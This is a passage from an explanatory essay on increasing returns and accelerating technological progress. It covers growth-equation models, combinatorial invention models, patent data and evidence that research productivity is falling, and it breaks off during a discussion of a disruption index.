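# Increasing returns in technology, and why some transformative advances can arrive sooner than expected

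## What are increasing returns, and what would make progress accelerate?

An activity has increasing returns when doing more of it makes each further unit cheaper, easier or more valuable. In technology, one advance helps with the next. Better steel makes better machine tools, which make steel cheaper to work. Some writers conclude that technological progress speeds up, so a major advance can arrive well before extrapolation from the past would suggest. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about "ever accelerating progress". The inventor Ray Kurzweil later called his version of the idea the law of accelerating returns. Economists came to the subject while trying to explain why rich countries keep getting richer, and most of the exact definitions are theirs.

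Returns describe how output changes as inputs increase. When returns are diminishing, a gardener who doubles the fertiliser on a vegetable bed gets more vegetables, but less than twice as many. When returns are constant, a baker who opens a second bakery with the same ovens, staff and flour as the first bakes twice as much bread. Cooking soup can have increasing returns to time, though not to ingredients. Soup for eight takes only slightly longer to make than soup for four, so doubling the cooking time can much more than double the amount of soup. Sandberg quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought that nature's part in production tended towards diminishing returns and the human part towards increasing returns, because more labour and capital usually lead to better organisation.

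Economists use "returns to scale" to describe how output changes when a producer doubles every input at once. A bakery that does this should double its output, but the same rule doesn't hold for ideas.

### Why ideas give increasing returns to scale

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a loaf of bread or an hour of a surgeon's time. It is non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up, as with a design or a formula. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each child needs a separate glass of the solution, but the same recipe works for all of them, and nobody has to discover it again. Skill is rival, because training a second person to add numbers takes as much effort as training the first,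 and each person can work in only one place at a time.

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) shows how increasing returns can arise. Romer shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for work centred on this paper. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. That is 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion megabytes, evidently a slip for bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output to 4 million without further engineering, because both factories can use the same design. Now suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and that 20,000 hours would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. The two factories would then produce 6 million megabytes a year, so doubling every input would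 have tripled the output.

In symbols, let A be the stock of knowledge, X all the rival inputs, F(A, X) the output, and λ any number above 1. Copying the factory gives

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X),

and so, as long as more knowledge is of any use,

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

The inequality doesn't specify how strongly returns increase. Output triples in the disk-drive example only because Romer assumes that an extra 10,000 hours of research would produce a drive with 50% more capacity. If those hours produced only a 21-megabyte drive, returns would still be increasing, but barely. How much additional research improves a technology is a separate question, which will be important below.

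Non-rivalry also means that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, rather than on ideas per person. Jones points out that a new computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet could do the same for any number of workers.

Technology feeds back on itself because a new design adds to what other inventors know as well as to output. Romer imagines an inventor with a patent on widgets. Nobody else may make widgets without permission, but another inventor may read the patent application, learn from it, and design a "wodget".

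### The growth equation and its three cases

Returns to scale describe production at a single moment. To get at speed, economists need an equation for how knowledge changes, and a common one is

dA/dt = cA^φ.

Here dA/dt is the new knowledge that researchers produce per year, and φ (phi), the knowledge exponent, measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up new knowledge. The constant c covers everything else, mainly the number of researchers. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) writes the equation as dA/dt = νL_A·A^φ, where L_A is the number of researchers and ν is a productivity constant, so c equals νL_A when L_A stays the same.

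When φ is positive, past discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". When φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, just as each fish caught from a pond of 100 makes the next harder to catch. Both effects may operate in the same field, and φ is their net result.

Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(φ−1), and this is where the value 1 becomes a dividing line:

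- If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates.
- If φ equals 1, A drops out and the rate stays at c. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes.
- If φ is above 1, the rate rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

If A = 1 at the start and c = 0.02 a year, all three cases begin at 2 percent growth. The solutions are (1 + 0.01t)² for φ = 0.5, e^(0.02t) for φ = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.01t)² for φ = 1.5, where t is the number of years. The table gives the level of knowledge, with the growth rate at that date in brackets.

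| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 (2.0%) | 1.00 (2.0%) | 1.00 (2.0%) |
| 20 | 1.44 (1.7%) | 1.49 (2.0%) | 1.56 (2.5%) |
| 50 | 2.25 (1.3%) | 2.72 (2.0%) | 4.00 (4.0%) |
| 90 | 3.6 (1.1%) | 6.0 (2.0%) | 100 (20%) |
| 100 | 4.0 (1.0%) | 7.4 (2.0%) | infinite |

With φ = 1.5, successive doublings of knowledge take 29, 21, 15 and 10 years. With φ = 0.5, they take 41, 59 and 83 years.

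An observer at year 20 could hardly tell which column the data came from. The hyperbolic case is only about 8 percent ahead of the slowing one by then. Knowledge has no natural unit, so anyone tracking it has to use a proxy, such as productivity, patents or transistors per chip, and the proxy's errors could easily be that large.

In some real fields, it may be just as hard to tell where growth is heading. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates how long growth would take to fall from 2 percent a year to halfway towards a long-run rate of 1 percent, while the number of researchers grows steadily. With φ at about −2, his rough figure for the American economy, it would take 14 years. With φ at 0.8, his figure for computer chips, it would take 203 years. In a field like that, growth could look steady throughout a researcher's career even as it slowly declined.

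Nobody takes the infinity at year 100 literally. Sandberg describes work by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who rule out φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He replies that a model need not hold forever. An infinity in the formula marks a point where something the model leaves out must take over, and the formula may still fit well at earlier dates. That seems right, but the formula is least trustworthy just before the infinite date, which is the period that produces the most dramatic predictions of early arrival.

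A very small change to a growth equation can also turn exponential growth into something faster. Sandberg reports equations by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which growth exceeds the φ = 1 case only by a logarithmic term. If dA/dt = (1 + log A)A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity in finite time. No realistic set of measurements could distinguish the two equations early on.

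### Increasing returns without acceleration

Each advance can help the next without progress accelerating. In the φ = 0.5 column, past knowledge does help, and the yearly addition to knowledge rises from 0.020 at the start to 0.038 in year 90. But the stock of knowledge grows proportionally faster than the yearly additions, so the percentage growth rate drops by almost half.

φ has to be 1 just for the percentage rate to hold steady with a constant number of researchers. This means that doubling the stock of knowledge must double what each researcher discovers in a year. Romer made this strong assumption, and acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose it partly for mathematical convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

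*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) soon challenged the assumption that φ = 1. If it were true, the growth rate should keep rising as the number of researchers grows, but the record of the industrial economies did not show this. In a later essay on Romer, Jones pointed out that even if knowledge were rival, like a machine, a constant number of researchers would still produce exponential growth as long as φ = 1 in the equation for new ideas. The steady growth in Romer's model therefore comes from the choice of φ, and non-rivalry would not produce it alone.

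Growth can stay steady with φ below 1 if research effort keeps growing. When the number of researchers rises at a rate n, knowledge in Jones's model eventually grows at a rate of n/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5 and 1 percent more researchers each year, knowledge grows at 2 percent a year indefinitely. Once the number of researchers stops rising, growth fades as in the φ = 0.5 column.

This opens another route to acceleration. Suppose φ is 0.5 but society uses its new wealth and tools to expand research, so that research effort rises in proportion to A. Then c is no longer constant but proportional to A, and the right-hand side becomes A^0.5 × A, or A^1.5. Progress is now hyperbolic, even though knowledge alone helps researchers only modestly. Sandberg describes a fuller model of this kind, with capital as an input to research, in which growth can explode even with a fixed population once the exponents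 on knowledge and capital add up to more than 1. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on both φ and how progress affects the supply of research.

Sandberg concludes that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. This seems to contradict Jones mostly because the two define increasing returns differently. Sandberg means feedback that is stronger than proportional, with φ above 1 or an equivalent loop. Jones counts returns as increasing whenever more knowledge is useful at all, a much weaker condition that almost any technology meets.

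### What "sooner than expected" means

An advance arrives sooner than expected when it comes before a date that someone forecast for it. This can happen because progress was fast or because the forecast was bad.

In the worked example, suppose a forecaster at year 20 fits a constant percentage growth rate to the data so far and uses it to predict when knowledge will reach level 4. If the true φ is 1.5, the fitted rate is 2.2 percent a year and the forecast is year 62, but knowledge reaches level 4 in year 50, 12 years earlier than forecast. For level 100, the same method predicts year 206, and the true date is year 90. If φ is instead 0.5, the fitted rate is 1.8 percent a year and the forecast for level 4 is year 76, but knowledge reaches it in year 100, 24 years later than forecast.

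If the forecaster expects the same absolute gain every year instead of a constant growth rate, the forecast is a straight line. On the φ = 0.5 data, that line reaches level 4 in year 136. The technology actually reaches it in year 100, 36 years earlier than forecast, even though its percentage growth has been falling all along. It arrives early because the forecaster drew the wrong curve, not because progress accelerated in the sense that matters here.

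Observers can also misread steady progress. Sandberg describes a scenario, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence improves by the same amount each year from a very low start. People are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, so they notice almost no change for a long time. Then the machines pass through the narrow human range, and the change looks sudden.

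An early arrival is therefore weak evidence of acceleration until we know how the forecaster estimated the date. And if progress is speeding up but forecasters have allowed for it, advances need not arrive sooner than expected.

### The argument for early arrival

Put as a chain of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Advances in technology make later advances easier, cheaper or more valuable.
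2. This help, together with any growth in research effort, more than makes up for the rising difficulty of what remains to discover, so the percentage rate of progress goes up.
3. The faster progress reaches the particular advance in question, and no bottleneck (a step that holds back the whole process however fast the other steps become) delays it.
4. Progress does not level off, at a physical limit or any other ceiling, before the advance arrives.
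5. Forecasters project the past rate of progress forward, so their dates leave out the speed-up.

If all five hold, the advance arrives before its forecast date.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, but on its own it is compatible with growth that fades away. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which also has to hold for long enough, and φ may not stay constant. Jones compares research to a diamond mine with rich veins among poor ones, and says ideas could become ever easier to find until they suddenly run out. Premise 5 is about people rather than technology, and it could stop being true as soon as forecasters learn to fit better curves.

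Another version of the argument does not need premise 2. Some technologies may be of little use until the last component is in place, so years of steady work show almost no result and then a large one all at once. Even if progress does not accelerate, such an advance can arrive sooner than forecasters expect if they judge how near it is by the results they can see.

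## How can existing technologies make new ones easier to invent?

Inventors mostly combine existing devices and methods, which economists call recombination. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, thinks the economist Joseph Schumpeter was probably the first to point out that most technical progress works this way. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, credit the sociologist William Ogburn, who made the observation in 1922. The economist W. Brian Arthur later built a theory on this idea in *The Nature of Technology* (2009).

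*The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) uses GPS as an example. GPS is made from atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. An atomic clock contains lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers, which have parts of their own. Engineers who had none of these intermediate devices would have to combine at least 13 components to make GPS, but they need only three if the devices already exist. GPS has since become a component itself, in guided missiles and earthquake monitors.

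In 1912, radio engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a pure wave. Building on these, engineers developed continuous-wave transmitters and receivers, and then broadcasting.

Recombination can't explain every technology, because the first components had no earlier ones to build on. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, adds that engineers occasionally harness a newly discovered natural phenomenon, which gives them a building block they couldn't have made by combining old ones.

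### A simulation with logic circuits

Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tried out the idea in a computer simulation, published in the journal *Complexity* in 2006. The technologies in their simulation were logic circuits, which turn one set of 0s and 1s into another. The simulation started with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. It also had a list of needs, which were useful functions a circuit might perform, from simple negation to adding two 8-bit numbers.

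At each step, the program picked up to 12 existing circuits, wired them together at random and compared the results with the list of needs. It kept a new circuit as a building block for later steps if it came closer to meeting a need than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer components.

Within 250,000 steps, the most successful runs had produced a circuit that adds 4-bit numbers and another that tests whether two such numbers are equal. When Arthur and Polak limited the list of needs to those that lead towards addition, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the 16 inputs and 9 outputs of an 8-bit adder, and only one of them adds correctly, so a blind search would have had practically no chance of finding it.

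They then removed one item from the shorter list, the full adder, which adds two bits and a carry. Without it, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Replacing the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size also gave worse results. So the simpler circuits had to be worth keeping for their own sake, as well as being possible parts of a complex one. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book, Arthur suggests that radar might not have developed without radio and people's need for radio communication.

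Long stretches passed with little progress before a key circuit set off a burst of new circuits. In Arthur's illustration, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders following fairly quickly. Someone who tracked only which needs the program had met would have had little warning of the 4-bit adder.

Arthur and Polak made recombination easier in their simulation by writing a list of needs that build on one another, since a large adder is a chain of smaller ones. When they asked for complicated random functions instead, the program often failed. Its progress also depended on how widely it searched. With the full list of needs, it built a wide range of circuits, most of which didn't help with addition, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder.

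### Counting the combinations

Inventors can combine 10 components into 45 different pairs and 120 different triples. With 20 components, they can make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, which is about 4 times as many pairs and 9.5 times as many triples. If they can combine any number of components at once, 10 components allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, and 20 allow over a million.

Suppose some fixed share of these combinations work. Each success adds a component, which adds more combinations, some of which also work. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the name "adjacent possible" for everything that lies one step away from what already exists, and he and several colleagues have turned the idea into an equation, the TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible"). Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it in a form equivalent to

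M(next step) = (1 − μ)M + α₂C(M, 2) + α₃C(M, 3) + … + α_M C(M, M).

Here M is the number of items that exist now, and μ is the share of them that falls out of use at each step. C(M, 2) is the number of possible pairs of items, C(M, 3) the number of triples, and so on. Each α is the share of combinations of that size that yield something new. α would normally be smaller for larger combinations, because it is harder to make many parts work together.

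If every combination works and nothing falls out of use, a world that starts with 2 items has 3 after one step. Those three items can form three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to 7 after the second step. The total reaches 127 after the third step and about 10^38 after the fourth.

When a more realistic share of combinations succeed, the number of items barely grows for a long time, then shoots up. If one combination in a hundred works, however many items it contains, the original 2 items take just over 50 steps to become 3. After 76 steps there are only about 5, but at step 85 the number passes 10 billion. With one success in 10,000, the rise comes after 7,800 steps and is just as abrupt. The rise is so sudden because each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since inventors can make every old combination with or without it. Each wait for a new item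 is therefore at most half as long as the one before.

Letting items fall out of use makes surprisingly little difference. In the one-in-a-hundred case, a loss rate above 0.5 percent per step wipes out everything. But at 0.4999 percent, just below that limit, Cortês and colleagues still get an explosion, at step 686 instead of step 85. Only a very exact balance between gains and losses delays the explosion for long.

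In another version, inventors mostly improve single items, at 1 percent per step, and very rarely combine several. The number of items grows exponentially until it reaches about 17, around step 210, and then explodes. Until then, the curve is so close to a plain exponential that a forecaster would have essentially no warning.

### When do combination models reach infinity?

Strictly, the TAP equation never reaches infinity, because it moves in steps that each add a finite number of items. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) proves that it does in continuous time. One of the paper's special cases makes the reasoning easy to follow.

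Suppose each pair of items produces a new item once per unit of time on average. Two items make one pair, so the third item takes an average of 1 unit to arrive. Three items make three pairs, so the fourth takes 1/3. The next waits are 1/6, 1/10 and 1/15. Continued forever, these waits add up to 2, so infinitely many inventions would arrive in an average of 2 units of time. If inventors could only modify single items, each at the same rate, the waits would be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That sum grows without limit, and the number of items grows exponentially.

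The general condition for an explosion is weak. Steel and colleagues show that if items never disappear and the process can start, an explosion is certain as long as some combinations of two or more items can succeed. If items can disappear, the process either dies out or explodes.

All this assumes that old items remain as useful for new combinations as recent ones. In the first model in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014), inventors combine k inventions at a time, but an invention's usefulness declines as a power γ of its age, measured by the number of inventions made since. The knowledge exponent φ is then k(1 − γ), and the number of inventions reaches infinity in finite time only if φ is above 1. If inventors combine pairs, γ must be below 0.5.

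In their second model, inventions age exponentially, so inventors almost never use anything beyond a certain age. Growth eventually becomes linear, with the same number of inventions every year, however many components each one combines. Early growth is still hyperbolic, so a forecaster who fitted a curve only to the early data would wrongly predict that the number of inventions would reach infinity.

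### Why more combinations need not mean faster progress

Someone has to develop each combination to find out whether it works, which is the starting point of Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, the number of pairs of ideas grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas, which on its own would produce faster-than-exponential growth. But turning a pair into something usable takes research spending, and the chance of success depends on how much researchers can spend on each pair. The pairs soon outnumber what any economy could afford to develop, and from then on the number of new ideas depends on the research budget rather than the number of pairs. Bresnahan describes this limit as the cost of processing information, which grows without bound as the ideas multiply.

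To see how much the budget matters, suppose there are 20 components, one pair in ten works, and each success becomes a new component. In the first year, researchers develop all 190 pairs and get 19 new components. The table shows what happens in later years if they can develop every untried pair, if their budget grows in proportion to the number of components, or if it stays at 190 pairs a year.

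| Year | Every untried pair | Budget grows with components | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 94 | 76 | 58 |
| 3 | 457 | 148 | 77 |
| 4 | about 10,400 | 289 | 96 |

The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth, with the number of components nearly doubling every year. Weitzman's economy eventually grows in much the same way, because richer societies can spend more on research. So growth in his model need not fade, but it stops being explosive. Anything that made testing much cheaper would raise the limit.

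Jones reaches a similar conclusion in a different way in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). He assumes that researchers can find the best of all the recipes that the known ingredients allow, without counting the cost of testing each combination. But most recipes are poor, and very good ones are extremely rare.

Suppose the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that a recipe is better than x is e^(−x). The best of K recipes will then have a quality of about ln K + 0.58. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes, since each ingredient can be in or out, and the best is about 7.5 times as good as the average. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes, and the best is 14.4 times as good. Thirty ingredients allow about a billion, and the best is 21.4 times as good. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds only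 about 0.7 to the quality of the best one.

Quality therefore rises only linearly with the number of ingredients, even though the number of recipes grows much faster. For quality to grow at a constant percentage rate, the number of ingredients has to grow exponentially, which takes more and more research.

The effect of adding ingredients depends heavily on the assumption that excellent recipes are so rare. If the chance of beating x fell only as 1/x², each new ingredient would raise the quality of the best recipe by about 41 percent. Adding ingredients at a constant rate would then produce exponential growth, and adding them at an accelerating rate would produce faster than exponential growth. Whether recombination speeds up progress therefore depends on how often a combination turns out to be extraordinarily good, which nobody can infer from the number of combinations.

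Fink and Teimouri have some indirect evidence from words made of letters, dishes made of ingredients and therapies made of drugs. They treated a combination as a single new component and calculated whether people choosing components at random could then make more words, dishes or therapies. This was true of 9,839 of the 65 million combinations of ingredients, about 3 percent of the combinations of letters and 44 percent of the combinations of drugs. In all three fields, at least 96 percent of the useful combinations were themselves complete products, like the circuits that met a need in Arthur and Polak's simulation. Fink and Teimouri measured how useful a combination was as a building block, rather than the quality that matters in Jones's model, but their figures suggest that the share of helpful combinations varies enormously between fields.

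An existing technology can also make the next one easier to invent just by being on sale, where other inventors can see it. Before that, inventors may not know about each other. Bresnahan models two inventions, A and B, that are worth more together than apart. Suppose A costs 10 to develop and is worth 8 alone, and its inventor would receive another 6 from the combination with B. If she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of finding a partner like B, she can expect a loss of 0.8 (8 − 10 + 0.2 × 6). Once B is on the market, she can see what it does and design A to fit. If that raises the chance to 80 percent, she can expect a gain of 2.8.

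### What US patents show

US patent examiners describe what is new about each invention using one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010, treating each code as a component and each patent's set of codes as a combination.

Of all patents, 77 percent carry at least two classification codes. Nearly half had only one in the nineteenth century, but that share fell to about 12 percent by the end of the period studied. About 60 percent of patents have a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and the rest reuse an existing one. That ratio hardly changed in almost two hundred years.

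New technology codes accumulated as fast as patents until about 1870, then slowed sharply. By the late nineteenth century there were about 150,000 codes, nearly as many as today. Since then, inventors have worked almost entirely by combining kinds of technology that already had codes.

Inventors are in no danger of running out of new combinations. The 161,000 codes that the US patent office uses to classify technologies make about 13 billion pairs, even without larger combinations, and the office had granted fewer than 10 million patents by 2010. Many of the unused pairs are surely worthless, such as Youn and colleagues' example of a toothbrush that makes espresso.

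The slowdown in new codes may be partly an artefact of how patents are classified. A new technology may not get its own code for some time, and when the patent office does add one, it reclassifies older patents that fit. The codes also don't measure how much research went into each patent. There is good evidence that invention is mostly recombination, but it doesn't settle whether recombination makes invention faster.

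Solé and colleagues estimated how the yearly growth in US patents depends on the total so far. The exponent in that relationship, which plays the same role as φ, was about 1 during the industrial revolution, about 0.5 for a long period afterwards, and well above 1 in the last decades before 2010 (the paper gives both 1.5 and 2). Extending the trend from those last decades forward gave an infinite number of patents in 2027.

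That date is not a serious forecast, and the model's exponent keeps changing, so there is little reason to trust its latest value. Solé and colleagues warn that economic conditions and patent-office policy affect the counts, and that choosing which years to fit is hard. A forecaster who fitted the middle period would have expected growth to fade.

### Is the TAP equation more than curve fitting?

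The boldest use of the TAP equation is to explain the Industrial Revolution. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) measure technology by the number of kinds of goods in the world. They put this number into a standard production function with capital and population, and chose the parameters so that the model roughly matched world output from AD 1 to 2015. The model produces a long flat stretch and then a sudden take-off. They conclude that the same tinkering had been going on all along, that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, and that its location in England was largely an accident. *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) calls the explosion "inevitable" once the process had begun.

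The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls the model a curve-fitting exercise. The model fixes P, the probability that a plausible combination succeeds, at about 0.0006, and he sees no argument for that value except that it gives a good fit. He also objects that the model excludes combinations of more than four goods, when even a pencil has five basic parts.

The pencil is a weak example, because people can combine a product's many parts in stages, as they did with GPS. But Diamond is right that the limit of four matters a lot. The long flat stretch that the model is supposed to explain depends on this chosen cut-off. With the published parameters and 50 goods at the start, the equation adds about 0.3 of a new good in the first period. Without the limit, the same formula adds about 30 million.

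The good fit is also only limited evidence for the model. The model takes population from historical estimates, so part of the simulated rise in output comes from the recorded rise in population. And many models with φ above 1 produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so the shape of the curve doesn't show that combination was the cause.

Diamond's other main complaint is that the model leaves out inventors and entrepreneurs. If P is a constant, nothing people do can change it. Yet laws, funding and individual persistence plausibly affect how many combinations succeed, and a model without them can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England. Diamond adds that progress doesn't have to mean more kinds of goods. The assembly line raised output by making identical cars, and the iPhone replaced a phone, a music player and a camera.

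Koppl and colleagues had already answered part of this in their 2018 paper. They accept that rulers who seize goods discourage invention, and they treat this as a lower P, but they argue that even a very low P eventually leads to take-off. Diamond's reply to this line of argument is that bad enough institutions could push P to zero.

Even if P stays above zero, the explosion can take a very long time to arrive. In the version of the model that Steel and colleagues solve, the average wait is proportional to 1/P, so a country with a tenth of the success rate would wait ten times as long, on average, for its industrial revolution. An eventual take-off is also guaranteed only if technologies don't disappear faster than people invent them. The 2018 model has no separate term for losses, and in the versions that have one, a low enough success rate leads to extinction.

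Diamond also doubts the TAP equation's implication that technology is still speeding up. He cites several economists who think it has been slowing down.

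## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Research effort in the United States has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, yet the economy's productivity grows no faster than it did then. Economists who doubt that technology is speeding up can cite this mismatch. The fullest study of it is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Charles Jones (whose growth equation has the exponent φ) and colleagues. A 2017 working paper of the same title had already set out their method and data.

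### Measuring research productivity

Research productivity is the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. Bloom and colleagues usually measure improvement as percentage growth, for example in transistors per chip or bushels per acre. They measure effort as research spending divided by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If they divided by consumer prices instead, effort would seem to rise whenever researchers got a pay rise, even if nobody hired another one. Dividing by wages also allows for the possibility that new recruits are less able, since they would earn less and so add less to the total.

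This measure is a direct test of φ. Dividing Jones's equation, dA/dt = νL_A·A^φ, by A and by the number of researchers, L_A, gives

research productivity = νA^(φ−1).

So research productivity stays constant if φ is 1, and falls as knowledge accumulates if φ is below 1.

### The case of computer chips

From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. That is steady growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Over the same period, the research effort of the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. If φ were 1, this would have made growth 18 times as fast, and by 2014 the transistor count would have been doubling every six weeks. Growth stayed the same, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18.

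These numbers give a rough estimate of φ. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the transistor count by about 3 million. If that much progress cut research productivity by a factor of 18, φ is about 0.81, close to the 0.8 that Jones uses for chips. The same equation implies that if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the count would have risen only about a thousandfold by 2014, and each doubling would by then have taken about eight years.

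Depending on which research they counted, Bloom and colleagues found that productivity fell by a factor of 8 to 26, which puts φ between 0.86 and 0.78. Counting Intel alone gives a factor of 347, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one firm. Some of the fall may come from researchers duplicating each other's work. Bloom and colleagues also consider the case where ideas rise only with the 3/4 power of effort, which shrinks the factor of 18 to about 9.

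### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Research productivity has fallen in most of the other fields they examined.

| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity as a whole | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down by a factor of 41 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down by a factor of 52 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | up 6-fold | down by a factor of 12 |
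| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | up 11-fold | down by a factor of 4 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | up 9-fold | down by a factor of 5 |
| Years of life saved from cancer | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down by a factor of 5 |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down by a factor of 25 |

The first row uses total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Most of the row's 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of 2.

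Some of the other rows depend heavily on what counts as research. The crop figures cover only work on the seeds themselves. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, research productivity falls by a factor of 12 for corn, rather than 52, and rises for cotton. For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting published clinical trials. When they counted all publications on cancer instead, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2.

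The decline isn't always steady either. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, and drug research has partly recovered since 2007. MIT Sloan's summary of the study quotes the suggestion that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder.

### Growth that depends on more and more researchers

The figure for the whole economy extends Jones's 1995 objection that if φ were 1, growth should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. If growth had started at 2 percent a year, that change alone should have raised it to 6 percent, even with no increase in the workforce, but no rise close to that size occurred.

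With φ below 1, long-run growth depends instead on n, the growth rate of research effort, and equals n/(1 − φ). Jones's rough figure for φ in the American economy is −2. At that value, if effort grows at 4.3 percent a year, its average since the 1930s, productivity grows at 1.4 percent. If effort grows at only 1 percent, productivity growth eventually drops to 0.3 percent. Past growth has relied partly on a rising share of workers in research, which can't continue forever.

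Other economists saw a way to keep φ = 1. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, argued that a bigger market may lead to more kinds of product, each needing its own researchers. Suppose 100 researchers work on 10 products, and later 200 researchers work on 20. Each product still has 10 researchers and improves at the same rate as before. Research productivity has halved when measured across the whole economy, but ideas about any one product are as easy to find as ever.

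This is why Bloom and colleagues looked at single products such as chips and corn, where new varieties can't absorb the extra researchers. Their case studies have the opposite weakness, because each field might run out of ideas while inventors keep opening richer fields, as when electric power followed steam. But if new fields fully made up for the decline in old ones, productivity in the economy as a whole should have kept pace with research effort, and it fell far behind. New fields have surely offset some of the decline, but not all of it.

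### The burden of knowledge

Research may get harder partly because, as knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by specialising, which makes them depend more on colleagues.

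He assembled the patent histories of individual inventors and found the ages of 55,000 of them. Age at first invention, specialisation and team size were all rising at substantial rates, and the trends held across many technologies and research environments.

This could lower research productivity. Suppose inventors used to start at 25, retire at 65 and work in pairs, but now they start at 30 and need teams of three. Each has 35 working years instead of 40, and the same number of people make up a third fewer teams. Even if every team invents as fast as before, invention per researcher over a career falls by 42 percent. Recombination also becomes harder, because someone has to understand both components, or at least know a person who does.

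The trends fit this account but don't prove it. Teams might also grow because travel and communication have become cheaper, and people may study longer to compete for jobs. The burden can also get lighter when a discovery replaces old knowledge. Once James Watson and Francis Crick had worked out the structure of DNA, biologists no longer needed to master Linus Pauling's rival triple helix. If such discoveries were becoming rarer, the burden would grow faster.

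### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

A widely reported 2023 paper in *Nature* claimed roughly that new ideas are getting harder to find. In the preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They call a work disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on.

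They measure this with the CD index, which runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive). A paper's score is based on all works from the following five years that cite the paper, its references or both. It equals the number that cite only the paper minus the number that cite both, divided by the total. If 6 works cite only the paper, 2 cite both and 2 cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Watson and Crick's DNA paper scores 0.62. A Nobel-winning paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22.

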